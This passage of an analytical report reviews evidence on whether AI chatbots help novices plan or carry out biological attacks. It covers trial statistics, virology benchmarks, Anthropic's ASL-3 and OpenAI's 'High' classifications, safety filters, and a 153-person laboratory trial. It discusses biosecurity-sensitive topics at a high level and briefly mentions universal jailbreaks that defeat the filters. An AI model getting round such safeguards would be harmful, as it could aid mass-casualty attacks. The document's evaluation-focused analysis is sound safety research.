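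OpenAI had doubts about the method, writing that standard statistics are designed to avoid false alarms, but that missing a real effect may be much worse in a test for danger. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* and recommend that researchers publish results both with and without the correction.

### What a small trial can miss

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, if that effect is real. One of OpenAI's results shows how low this can be. On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least eight out of ten for accuracy, compared with one of the 25 without it. Marcus described this as a fourfold increase. But if GPT-4 made no difference and five of the 50 experts would have scored that well anyway, random assignment would put at least four of those five in the GPT-4 group about 17% of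 the time.

Suppose the fourfold increase is real, so that AI raises the share of experts who succeed from 4% to 16%. A new trial again has 25 people in each group and uses Fisher's exact test, a common method for small samples, at the usual 5% significance level.

- If one person succeeds without AI, at least seven must succeed with AI for the result to be significant.
- The most likely number of successes with AI is only four, and the chance of seven or more is about 9%.
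- Taking into account every number that might succeed without AI, the trial has a power of about 11%.

Such a trial would miss a real quadrupling of the success rate about nine times out of ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, a common target, researchers would need roughly 115 experts in each group.

RAND's main comparison had only 12 teams. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a difference of about one point, and would have needed ten times as many teams to detect one of 0.22. Even the one-point estimate overstates the study's sensitivity. A measured gap of roughly one point would have been just large enough to be significant, so if AI really did add one point, the study would have missed the effect about half the time. Their published numbers imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better. The study therefore cannot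 rule out an improvement of 0.8 points, which would be substantial for plans that average 3.5.

With so few teams, one unusual team can also shift the averages noticeably. One of the four internet-only teams spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario and got the lowest score of the four. Without that team, the internet-only average would rise from 3.52 to 3.70, and the gap between the groups would nearly double.

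"No significant difference" is therefore a much weaker claim than "no difference". To support a claim of no difference, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers decide beforehand how large a benefit would matter, then check whether the data rule out a benefit that large. They also suggest recruiting enough participants to have 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold improvement.

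Trials of that size are hard to arrange. OpenAI kept its own to 100 people partly because of cost and partly because every participant learns something about making biological weapons. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which grew out of a later attempt to design such a study, abandons significance tests on the grounds that the circumstances vary too much. It proposes describing in detail how AI changes what people do. Such descriptions would help developers decide which kinds of answer to restrict, but they would be hard to use for setting a threshold at which a company must act.

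### The sceptics' case and the reply

By the end of 2024 the published evidence was still limited. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) found four studies of whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks: the RAND and OpenAI studies, the MIT classroom exercise, and Anthropic's test of its Claude 3 model. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" but did not give the number of participants or enough detail to judge whether the result was significant. The RAND and OpenAI studies were not fully independent of each other, because Gryphon Scientific supplied judges to RAND and ran much of OpenAI's trial.

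Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with the internet. They argued mainly that information is only an early step in the chain from capability to harm, and they knew of no experiment that connected better information to success at any later step. They were similarly doubtful about specialised AI tools for designing proteins and genomes, which require expert users and depend on data that is scarce and expensive to produce.

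The point about the chain holds up well, and researchers were only starting to test the later steps. Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues report in *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (2024) that scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory began in July to assess how GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, could assist with routine laboratory work. A large randomised trial in a physical laboratory followed in 2025. But Peppin and colleagues put too much weight on the absence of significant results, because the two trials had so little statistical power that their results were consistent with either no benefit or a fairly large one.

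The other reply is that a result for one model is weak evidence about the next. Marcus made this point about GPT-4 and a future GPT-5, and RAND had left open whether the next generation of models would be good enough to help with an attack. Peppin and colleagues also accepted the point, calling biological harm from AI a future risk that it would be irresponsible to dismiss. By 2026 one of those colleagues, Stephen Casper, was speaking of credible risks within months.

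According to Peppin and colleagues, OpenAI found that its o1 model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but the company still rated the risk as limited because novices would lack the hands-on skills. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* said that models had made substantial progress since May 2024 on tests of expertise relevant to biological weapons, which made large-scale risks from near-future models harder to rule out.

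Still, better models do not always produce a measurable benefit in trials. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a much later study at Amazon, in which people with limited scientific training planned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Specialists sometimes rated the instructions in AI-assisted plans as equal to an expert's, but the study confirmed a material benefit only for radiological attacks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) finds that AI has so far helped people mainly with digital tasks and much less with physical ones.

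### Anthropic's eighteen months

On 31 October 2024, Anthropic called on governments to regulate frontier models. It wrote in *The case for targeted regulation* that governments "should urgently take action on AI policy in the next eighteen months" and that the window for preventing risks in advance "is closing fast". The eighteen months ended on 30 April 2026.

The eighteen months were a deadline for governments, not a prediction of when a catastrophe would happen. Anthropic restated its 2023 warning that within two to three years, frontier models might create "real risks in the cyber and CBRN domains" (CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), and said it believed the world was now "substantially closer" to such risks. This version is harder to test than Amodei's original, which specified that AI might supply every missing step in a biological attack.

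Anthropic and the sceptics hardly disagreed about the models of the day. Anthropic described the uplift from a frontier model as "still relatively small", but growing rapidly. Its public evidence for the growth came mostly from benchmarks. On the hardest part of a set of graduate-level science questions, the best score rose from 38.8% in November 2023 to 77.3% in September 2024, close to the 81.2% that human experts achieved. On a test of real programming problems, scores rose from about 2% to 49% in a year. These figures show how quickly a result from early 2024 could go out of date, but they do not measure uplift.

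Anthropic wanted companies to publish their safety policies and test results, and wanted a way to check that these were accurate. It preferred a federal law, with state laws as a fallback. California passed its frontier AI law in September 2025, seven months before the window closed, and Illinois followed in July 2026.

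## 2025: AI passes expert benchmarks and companies add biological safeguards

In April 2025, researchers published a test of whether chatbots could help fix a failing biology experiment, and the best models outscored specialists. In 2024, sceptics could still argue that chatbots knew textbook biology but lacked this skill. By mid-July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a product with new biological safeguards. Both companies said they did not know whether their product was dangerous enough to need the safeguards.

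### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test with researchers from the Center for AI Safety, MIT and the Brazilian university UFABC. They worked with virologists to write questions that nobody could answer with a quick web search. A typical question describes a virus, the cells it is growing in, the conditions and what has gone wrong, and asks for the most likely cause. Many questions include an image. The test covers tacit knowledge that people can put into words but rarely publish, such as the tricks experienced colleagues teach newcomers.

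Virologists with doctorates and internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, Chow reports in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that o3 beat 94% of the experts in their own specialities.

The scoring exaggerates the gap between the virologists' 22% and o3's 44%. Each question lists several statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for selecting all the true ones and none of the false ones. If each question has five statements and mistakes are independent, someone who judges 74% of statements correctly will get about 22% of questions right, and someone who judges 85% correctly will get about 44%. The finding that o3 beat 94% of the virologists is more informative because it depends less on the scoring rule.

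Models had probably outscored the average expert before the test became public. Chow reports that the June 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.9% and the October version 33.6%. Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, reached 57.4%, according to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's test results.

Other biology benchmarks followed the same pattern. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) compared models with human experts on about ten benchmarks, largely using data that Lenni Justen had published that year. The models were mostly behind the experts in early 2023, but two years later they were ahead on most of the benchmarks and close to a perfect score on many.

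Some of this lead depends on the question format. One of the benchmarks contains multiple-choice questions about faulty laboratory protocols, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did at least as well on it as the human comparison group. OpenAI rewrote 108 of these questions without the answer options, which is closer to real laboratory work, and gave them to 19 scientists with doctorates. The median scientist scored 42%, and every model OpenAI tested scored lower.

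### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties capability thresholds to sets of protections called AI Safety Levels. Until May 2025, the company released all its models under Level 2. Level 3, or ASL-3, is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Level 4 is for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes.

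Anthropic's announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, explains that the company must apply the stricter level if a model reaches the threshold or if the company has not yet established that the model is far enough below it. Claude Opus 4 launched under ASL-3 in May 2025 because of the second condition. In an interview reported in Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky, but that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

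Beating virologists on a written test did not trigger the decision. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the previous model, had already scored above the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test, and Anthropic had released it under Level 2. Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, also beat the experts and stayed at Level 2. Anthropic uses most of its tests to rule out danger, because a low score is good evidence that a model lacks an ability. If a model scores high, the company needs other evidence to determine whether it is dangerous.

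The most important of that other evidence was a planning trial that Anthropic describes in the two new models' system card, which reports their safety tests. Anthropic hired groups of eight to ten people through two contractors and gave them up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources. Others also had a Claude model without safeguards, which makes the trial a better test of Dario Amodei's 2023 warning than RAND's was. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans on the key steps.

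People with only the internet averaged 25%, those with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and those with Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times the internet-only score. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to that limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

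With so few participants, that was reasonable. Anthropic gives a margin of plus or minus 13 percentage points for both the internet-only and the Opus 4 averages. The interpretation that gives the narrowest confidence interval is that this margin is the typical spread between participants. In that case, if each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 1.8 to 3.6, with the 2.8 line well inside it.

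The upper threshold makes less sense because, as Ho and Berg point out, five times the internet-only score would be 125%. Anthropic's alternative criterion for significant risk, a gain of 80 percentage points, would have required a score of 105%. Unless scores could exceed 100%, the trial could only have shown that Opus 4 was safely below the threshold, never that it was above it. Anthropic did not publish the marking scheme, so outsiders cannot check how the scores work.

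All the participants made critical mistakes, though those who used Opus 4 made substantially fewer than the internet-only group. The average scores are a limited measure of danger, because a plan with a fatal error fails whether it scores 25% or 63%.

The other tests gave a mixed picture:

- On two long computer-based tasks about acquiring a virus, Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%, with five attempts at each. Anthropic counts anything above 80% as a sign of the dangerous ability.
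- On 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat experts on 17, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 had. Anthropic had set its level of concern at 27.
- Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the model over three days. They thought it substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

### OpenAI's first "High" classification

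OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for the user. It was the first product OpenAI classified as "High" capability for biological risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025). OpenAI applies this label to a model that could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. The company called the classification precautionary in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), writing that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could give such help.

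OpenAI gave cumulative progress as its reason. Its earlier models had already been on the verge of the High classification, and ChatGPT agent was slightly better. OpenAI believed that several improvements that might each look minor could together take a model over the threshold. A company that judges each model only against the one before it could pass the threshold without ever seeing a jump large enough to worry about, and OpenAI's approach avoids this problem.

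ChatGPT agent performed about as well as o3 on many of the tests, and its main advantage was in research. SecureBio gave it ten difficult questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that had no safeguards. They thought it could reduce days of research to minutes, which would mainly benefit graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. But it gave incorrect details that could set back a moderately experienced person by months and cost them thousands of dollars.

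The classification changed OpenAI's argument for why its products were safe. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had previously relied on its models' lack of dangerous abilities and now relied on safeguards for the first time. OpenAI also treated the reasoning model in *GPT-5* as High in biology, and it still treated its models that way a year later, in *GPT-5.6 August Update*.

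### The filters and what they cost

Both companies had already trained their models to refuse dangerous requests. The new safeguards add separate AI models that check what the user types and what the main model writes, and block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon.

Anthropic trained its filters on synthetic examples of prohibited, borderline and harmless conversations. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the filters initially covered only biological weapons and were not designed to block single, commonly available facts. OpenAI uses a fast filter to pick out conversations about biology, then a slower model to decide whether each answer is safe to show.

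On a set of deliberately difficult cases, OpenAI's second filter caught 84% of the dangerous material, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. A filter that misses 16% of dangerous material can still be a serious obstacle, because OpenAI expects that an attacker would need a model's help for weeks or months. If an attacker needs ten dangerous answers and each has an independent 16% chance of getting through, the chance that all ten get through on the first attempt is 0.16¹⁰, or about 1 in 90 million.

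In reality, attackers can rephrase a question and try again, although they risk losing their accounts. The filter's mistakes are also not independent, because a "universal jailbreak", a way of prompting that reliably defeats the safeguards, might let all ten answers through. Anthropic therefore concentrated on these jailbreaks and offered rewards for reporting them. Perrigo reports that by the launch of Opus 4, Anthropic had paid one researcher $25,000 for finding one and had fixed the weakness.

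The filters also block some legitimate science. Anthropic lets vetted organisations apply for exemptions, and OpenAI was setting up a similar scheme. ASL-3 also required better protection for the model's weights, because a thief could run a stolen model without any filters. Anthropic judged that the weights were still vulnerable to theft by states.

In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that for some models the filters accounted for close to 5% of inference costs, the costs of running a model for its users. Observer put Anthropic's projected 2025 revenue at $4.5 billion and its gross margin at 40%, which imply direct costs of $2.7 billion. If all of this went to inference and every model used the filters all year, 5% would be $135 million, which is a rough upper limit on what the filters cost.

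Amodei worried that competitors could save this money by leaving the filters out, and that others might follow. The companies had adopted their safety policies voluntarily and could change them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the policies of 12 companies and found that all of them did badly at defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Of the seven companies in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), only Anthropic had reported a trial of how much its model helped people.

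### From a test score to a weapon

Ho and Berg examined eight AI companies' biological risk tests and concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. The tests largely leave out manual skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test the most informative public benchmark, but even on that test a good score is much harder to interpret than a bad one. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* calls the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk "an open question".

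Ho and Berg also think that sceptics may exaggerate these obstacles. Many people already have access to suitable laboratories, and virologists who discuss the risks do not seem to regard manual skill as more important than other barriers. Anthropic ran a pilot study relevant to manual skill in 2024, in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that Claude made no visible difference, but that everyone did surprisingly well. The company suggested that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many people believed. This is very weak evidence, because the study had so few participants and the tasks were easy. Researchers ran a far larger laboratory trial, with 153 novices, in the summer of 2025.

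Benchmarks and planning trials don't measure whether anyone intends to carry out an attack. Amodei calls this the best objection to his own position. Someone capable of releasing a plague today is probably highly educated and has a promising career to lose, while the people who most want to kill at random often lack skill and discipline. AI could give those people the skill, but they might still lack the patience for a months-long project or prefer another kind of violence. Amodei replies that some terrorists are patient, that motives change, and that a single attacker would be enough. He would bet against an immediate attack once the capability becomes widespread, but sees a serious risk of one over several years.

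Amodei describes his company's measurements less carefully, writing that by mid-2025 models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. This resembles the 2.53-fold improvement in the planning trial, but that improvement was in participants' scores, and every participant made critical mistakes. If plans with such mistakes cannot work, the likelihood of success was zero with or without Claude. Anthropic has a model for converting trial results into real-world risk, but it has not published enough about it for outsiders to judge whether Amodei's figure is right.

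### Acting before the evidence is in

Despite their criticisms, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. The tests had made the danger from Opus 4 too plausible for the company to dismiss, though they had not shown that the model was dangerous.

One argument for acting at that point is that a good laboratory trial takes months to organise and run. METR notes that companies released four new frontier models during one such trial. Filters also take months to develop, and they improve with use, so a company that waits for proof before starting work on them may sell a dangerous model for months without adequate protection. OpenAI made a related argument in June 2025, saying it was not acceptable to "wait and see" whether a biological attack happened, as quoted in BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology* (2025).

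The other argument is that omitting necessary filters would do far more harm than adding unnecessary ones. Suppose filters cost $100 million a year, an epidemic would kill 100,000 people, and society values preventing each death at $10 million. The epidemic would then do $1 trillion of harm, counting only the deaths. The filters would be worth their cost if they reduced the yearly chance of such an epidemic by 0.01 percentage points, which is small compared with the increase of nearly one percentage point in Righetti's lone-wolf scenario.

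This calculation depends on the filters preventing attacks. If an attacker can switch to an equally capable model without filters, one company's filters may achieve very little. Such reasoning can also justify almost any expense if the imagined disaster is large enough. It is more convincing here because the measures were fairly cheap and the companies could undo them. Anthropic said it might remove the ASL-3 protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them.

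The two decisions therefore do not show that the warnings of 2023 had come true. The two years in Clifford's warning ended in June 2025, when Anthropic was still unsure whether its best model could significantly help someone with basic training make a weapon. The two to three years in Amodei's warning ended between July 2025 and July 2026. Halfway between those dates, he wrote that models were probably "approaching the point" where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not biology, through the whole process of making a weapon.

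## The 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, trying to teach themselves the main steps of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the best AI models then on sale. The research nonprofit Active Site ran the trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results.

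The two groups did about equally well on the main measure. The trial took place just as the time limits in the 2023 warnings were starting to run out, so the result is evidence about those warnings.

### Design

Active Site recruited adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates. Half studied a biological science, and about a third studied another science, engineering or mathematics. They were therefore similar to the people described in Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold.

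Participants were randomly assigned, 76 to the internet group and 77 to the AI group. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4 and o3, with GPT-5 added for the last two weeks. The companies' safety filters were off, which a fair test of Amodei's 2023 warning requires. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning their group.

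The participants had 39 sessions of four hours each to work on five tasks:

- micropipetting, which means measuring out very small amounts of liquid accurately
- cell culture, keeping human cells alive and growing over several generations
- molecular cloning, assembling pieces of DNA into a specified sequence
- virus production, getting cells to make a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself
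- RNA quantification, measuring how much of a particular RNA a sample contains

Cell culture, cloning and virus production made up the "core sequence", which models the essential steps in building a virus from its genetic code. The materials for the different tasks were unrelated, so nobody could combine them into anything dangerous.

Staff set the goals and taught safety but no methods. Participants had to find a procedure, work out how to use the equipment and pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. They could read online forums but could not post on them, email anyone for help or study at home. Software blocked AI tools for the internet group, including the AI summaries in search engines. Four people in that group admitted using AI occasionally, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

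The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, partly funded the trial and had a representative on the board that authorised publication. The design left little room for this to affect the result, because Active Site registered its main measure in advance and the scientists who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI. After the laboratory work had ended, the researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production because the supplies they had provided made the original mark too hard to reach. They did not yet know which participants were in which group.

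### Four finishers against five

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would give the AI group a result at least this good about 76% of the time. The test was one-sided, so it could detect a benefit from AI but not harm.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Success rate with AI divided by rate without (95% interval) |
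|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| Core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Only nine people finished, so chance could have reversed the order. Two more finishers in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%. Active Site had assumed much higher success rates when it planned the trial, with 18.8% of participants completing the core sequence without AI and 40.4% with it. Outside forecasters also expected AI to more than double the success rate.

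The planners correctly assumed that 53% of the internet group would succeed at cell culture. They were far too optimistic in assuming that 58.5% would succeed at cloning and 42% at virus production. As a result, the trial had much less statistical power than intended. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17%.

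The few successes came mostly from the same people. Nine participants succeeded at both cloning and virus production, compared with about four expected if success at one had been unrelated to success at the other. An average over all 153 novices may therefore obscure a small number who are good at everything and who matter most for security. The trial was too small to show whether AI helped them in particular.

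### Cell culture and the intermediate steps

The best evidence that AI helped comes from cell culture. The difference of 13.6 percentage points had a P value of 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The 95% interval runs from about 2 points worse with AI to 28 points better. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without, and the P value was 0.025. This comparison is less reliable, because people who kept attending may have differed from those who dropped out, and the dropouts may have differed between the groups.

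People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts instead of four. On the pipetting task, people typically made five attempts with AI and eight without.

Hong and colleagues did not correct for having tested several tasks, arguing that each measures a distinct skill. OpenAI had made such a correction in its 2024 trial. With a Bonferroni correction for the four tasks that counted as secondary outcomes, a result would have needed a P value below 0.0125 to be statistically significant, and none came close. Still, the higher success rate, the time saved and the smaller number of attempts together make a modest benefit in cell culture more likely than none.

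Counting only completed tasks also misses partial progress, so Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them, all but the final step of cloning. The researchers also analysed how far people got and estimated the probability that AI helped at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

The 21 wins out of 22 are weaker evidence than they may sound. Everyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so an early lead carries over into later counts. The same people also attempted all the tasks. The pattern fits a real but small advantage, mainly in getting started.

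### Which effects the trial rules out

Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues fitted one statistical model to all five tasks. The model assumes that AI's effect on one task is partly informative about its effect on the others, and it accounts for differences in participants' ability. The resulting estimate is that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

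Suppose that 20 out of 100 novices would succeed at such a task with the internet alone. The central estimate is that 28 would succeed with AI, with an interval from 15 to 52. A result below 20 would mean that AI made success less likely. Given the data and the model's assumptions, the probability that AI helps at all is about 86%. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the one they had planned, although the alternative models they tried gave broadly similar estimates.

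The trial is good evidence against very large effects. A tripling is outside the interval, and a fivefold improvement, the example Vaccaro and colleagues give of a safety concern, is far outside it. Amodei's suggestion of a doubling or tripling by mid-2025 therefore looks too high for novices doing laboratory work, though a rough calculation from the interval gives about a 13% chance of a doubling or more.

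In the planned analysis, the interval for the core sequence runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. That rules out the gain of nearly 22 points that Active Site had planned for. It also makes Righetti's lone-wolf scenario, in which an extra 10% of graduates could make a virus, look premature for these models, especially since the trial's virus was easier to make than the influenza-like one in the scenario.

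The trial does not rule out the small improvement that Hong and colleagues consider most likely. If AI multiplied every potential attacker's chance of success by 1.42 and nothing else changed, Righetti's estimate of the yearly chance of a lone-wolf epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 0.21%. This increase is much smaller than the scenario's sevenfold one, but it would not be trivial if an epidemic could kill millions.

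### Why the models did not help more

Cell culture follows a fairly standard procedure, and participants easily got step-by-step instructions for it from the models. For cloning, the models had to analyse DNA sequences and recommend specific materials, and they often got both wrong. People with AI first requested cloning materials sooner than the internet group did, but they were no quicker to request the right ones.

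In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method for joining them. They concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only thing holding the novices back. An expert might have noticed the errors, but a novice often cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one, or know what to ask next.

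This makes the result less reassuring about later models, because developers can correct bad advice more easily than they can improve a novice's manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that a 2026 model recommends the correct pieces and method. If everyone in the AI group had completed the cloning task, at most 18% could have completed the core sequence, because only 18% managed virus production. That would have been more than three times the actual rate. The limit might be higher if participants used the time they saved on cloning for the other tasks.

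Participants may also have used the models poorly. They sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40% never uploaded a picture to ChatGPT or Gemini, even though a struggling culture is an obvious thing to photograph and ask about. (The researchers could not count pictures sent to Claude.) People who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture, so practice alone does not seem to have helped much.

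Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. People in the AI group had several models to choose from, which may have split their votes, but the preference makes sense because a video can show how to handle cells without contaminating them and what healthy ones look like, which is hard to convey in text. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less than they had believed in the second week, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

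### Better results on a screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, found a much larger effect. Novices worked on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. With AI, they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The bottom of that interval is about equal to the top of the interval for a typical laboratory task.

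Participants in both studies had o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for at least part of the time, Claude Opus 4, so the choice of models does not explain the gap. On three of the four benchmarks with an expert comparison, Zhang and colleagues' novices also beat experts who had only the internet. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

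The study also has weaknesses. Ten people without a scientific background did the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between AI and the internet alone. Another 47 people, with technical backgrounds, did the coding tasks, typically one each. Three of the eight benchmarks use the same all-or-nothing scoring as the Virology Capabilities Test, which makes modest differences in knowledge look large. Even so, only a large error could explain the difference between this study's fourfold improvement and the laboratory trial's figure of 1.42.

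One reason for the gap is that in an on-screen test, participants can submit the model's answer as it is. Models alone often scored higher than novices using them, so many participants would have done better to copy the answer than to try to improve it. In a laboratory, a person has to carry out the answer with real equipment and can spoil the work at any point.

The questions also differed from those in benchmarks. Experts who write benchmark questions have already chosen the relevant facts and described them in the right terms, while a novice whose cells are dying must first notice that something is wrong and then describe it well enough for a model to help.

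The internet group could also learn from failed experiments, because participants saw when one failed and had weeks to look for the reason and try again. People answering benchmark questions got no such feedback, so those without AI had less chance to catch up. AI also cannot multiply novices' success by much where they already do well. Since 55% of the internet group completed cell culture, even a perfect assistant could have raised the rate by a factor of only 1.8.

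The result of an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory falls between these two, but the pilot was too small to support either. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes how ten employees with no wet-lab experience tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without completed all three days of work. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. If AI made no difference, the AI group would still finish at least that far ahead half the time by chance.

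The staff also helped people who were stuck, so the success rates are hard to interpret and the observations are more useful. In preparatory sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could process visual input and speak repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press red buttons on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this mistake, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

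### The dispute over tacit knowledge

In their review of the field, Chan and colleagues discuss the trial alongside an argument that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than most assessments assume. They present the argument as coming after the trial, but Brent and McKelvey (2025) first made it public in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* on 12 June 2025, two weeks before the trial began. The argument was therefore a kind of prediction, which the trial can help to test.

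Brent and McKelvey argue that people without formal training can carry out complex technical work from written instructions. One of their examples is the Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives for an attack in 2011. They identify "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and performing procedures, that a model can describe in words. In their tests, three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance for recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They conclude that assessments by companies and researchers underestimate the risk.

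The trial supports part of this. Biologists traditionally learn cell culture from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group learned it in eight weeks without one. In Anthropic's small 2024 pilot, everyone also did surprisingly well at easier procedures. If novices can learn such skills from videos and repeated failure, the need for tacit knowledge protects the public less than many people assumed.

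This does not mean that AI makes the danger much worse. The Norwegian attacker had no AI model, and the trial's internet group learned cell culture without one. If the barrier is weak, more people could succeed without AI, so the overall risk is higher but AI can add less to it. One successful attacker is also poor evidence of how often such people succeed, because failed attempts are less likely to become case studies.

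The poliovirus test has a different limitation, which is that Brent and McKelvey assessed what models said in conversations, not what a novice managed to do with the advice. In the trial, models newer than those they tested gave novices wrong answers about cloning. A knowledgeable person may ask better questions and get better answers, so the dispute is partly about who is using the model. The trial also suggests that both sides focused too much on manual skill and too little on whether novices could get correct advice and recognise it.

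### Other objections

The most obvious problem with the trial is the age of its models. By December 2026, most were about a year and a half old or older, and newer models were much better. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI can do. The internet group's results should remain useful for longer, because they show how much novices can achieve without AI, which experts disagreed widely about before the trial.

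Another objection is that novices are the wrong people to study. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology may benefit more, since they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. They would probably gain from a better model before novices did. If so, waiting for a trial of novices to show a large effect would mean acting late. The trial could not test this because it excluded anyone with much experience. Studying novices is still worthwhile, because they far outnumber trained biologists and several of the 2023 warnings were about untrained people. Studies in 2026 examined expert users.

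A determined attacker might also work harder than a student paid by the hour, even one with a bonus for finishing. The trial stopped after 156 hours, but an attacker could continue for months and get better at using AI. Righetti, a senior author of the trial, accepts in an essay for METR that such trials may underestimate what a model can do in the real world, partly because people need time to learn to use it and other developers need time to build tools for it.

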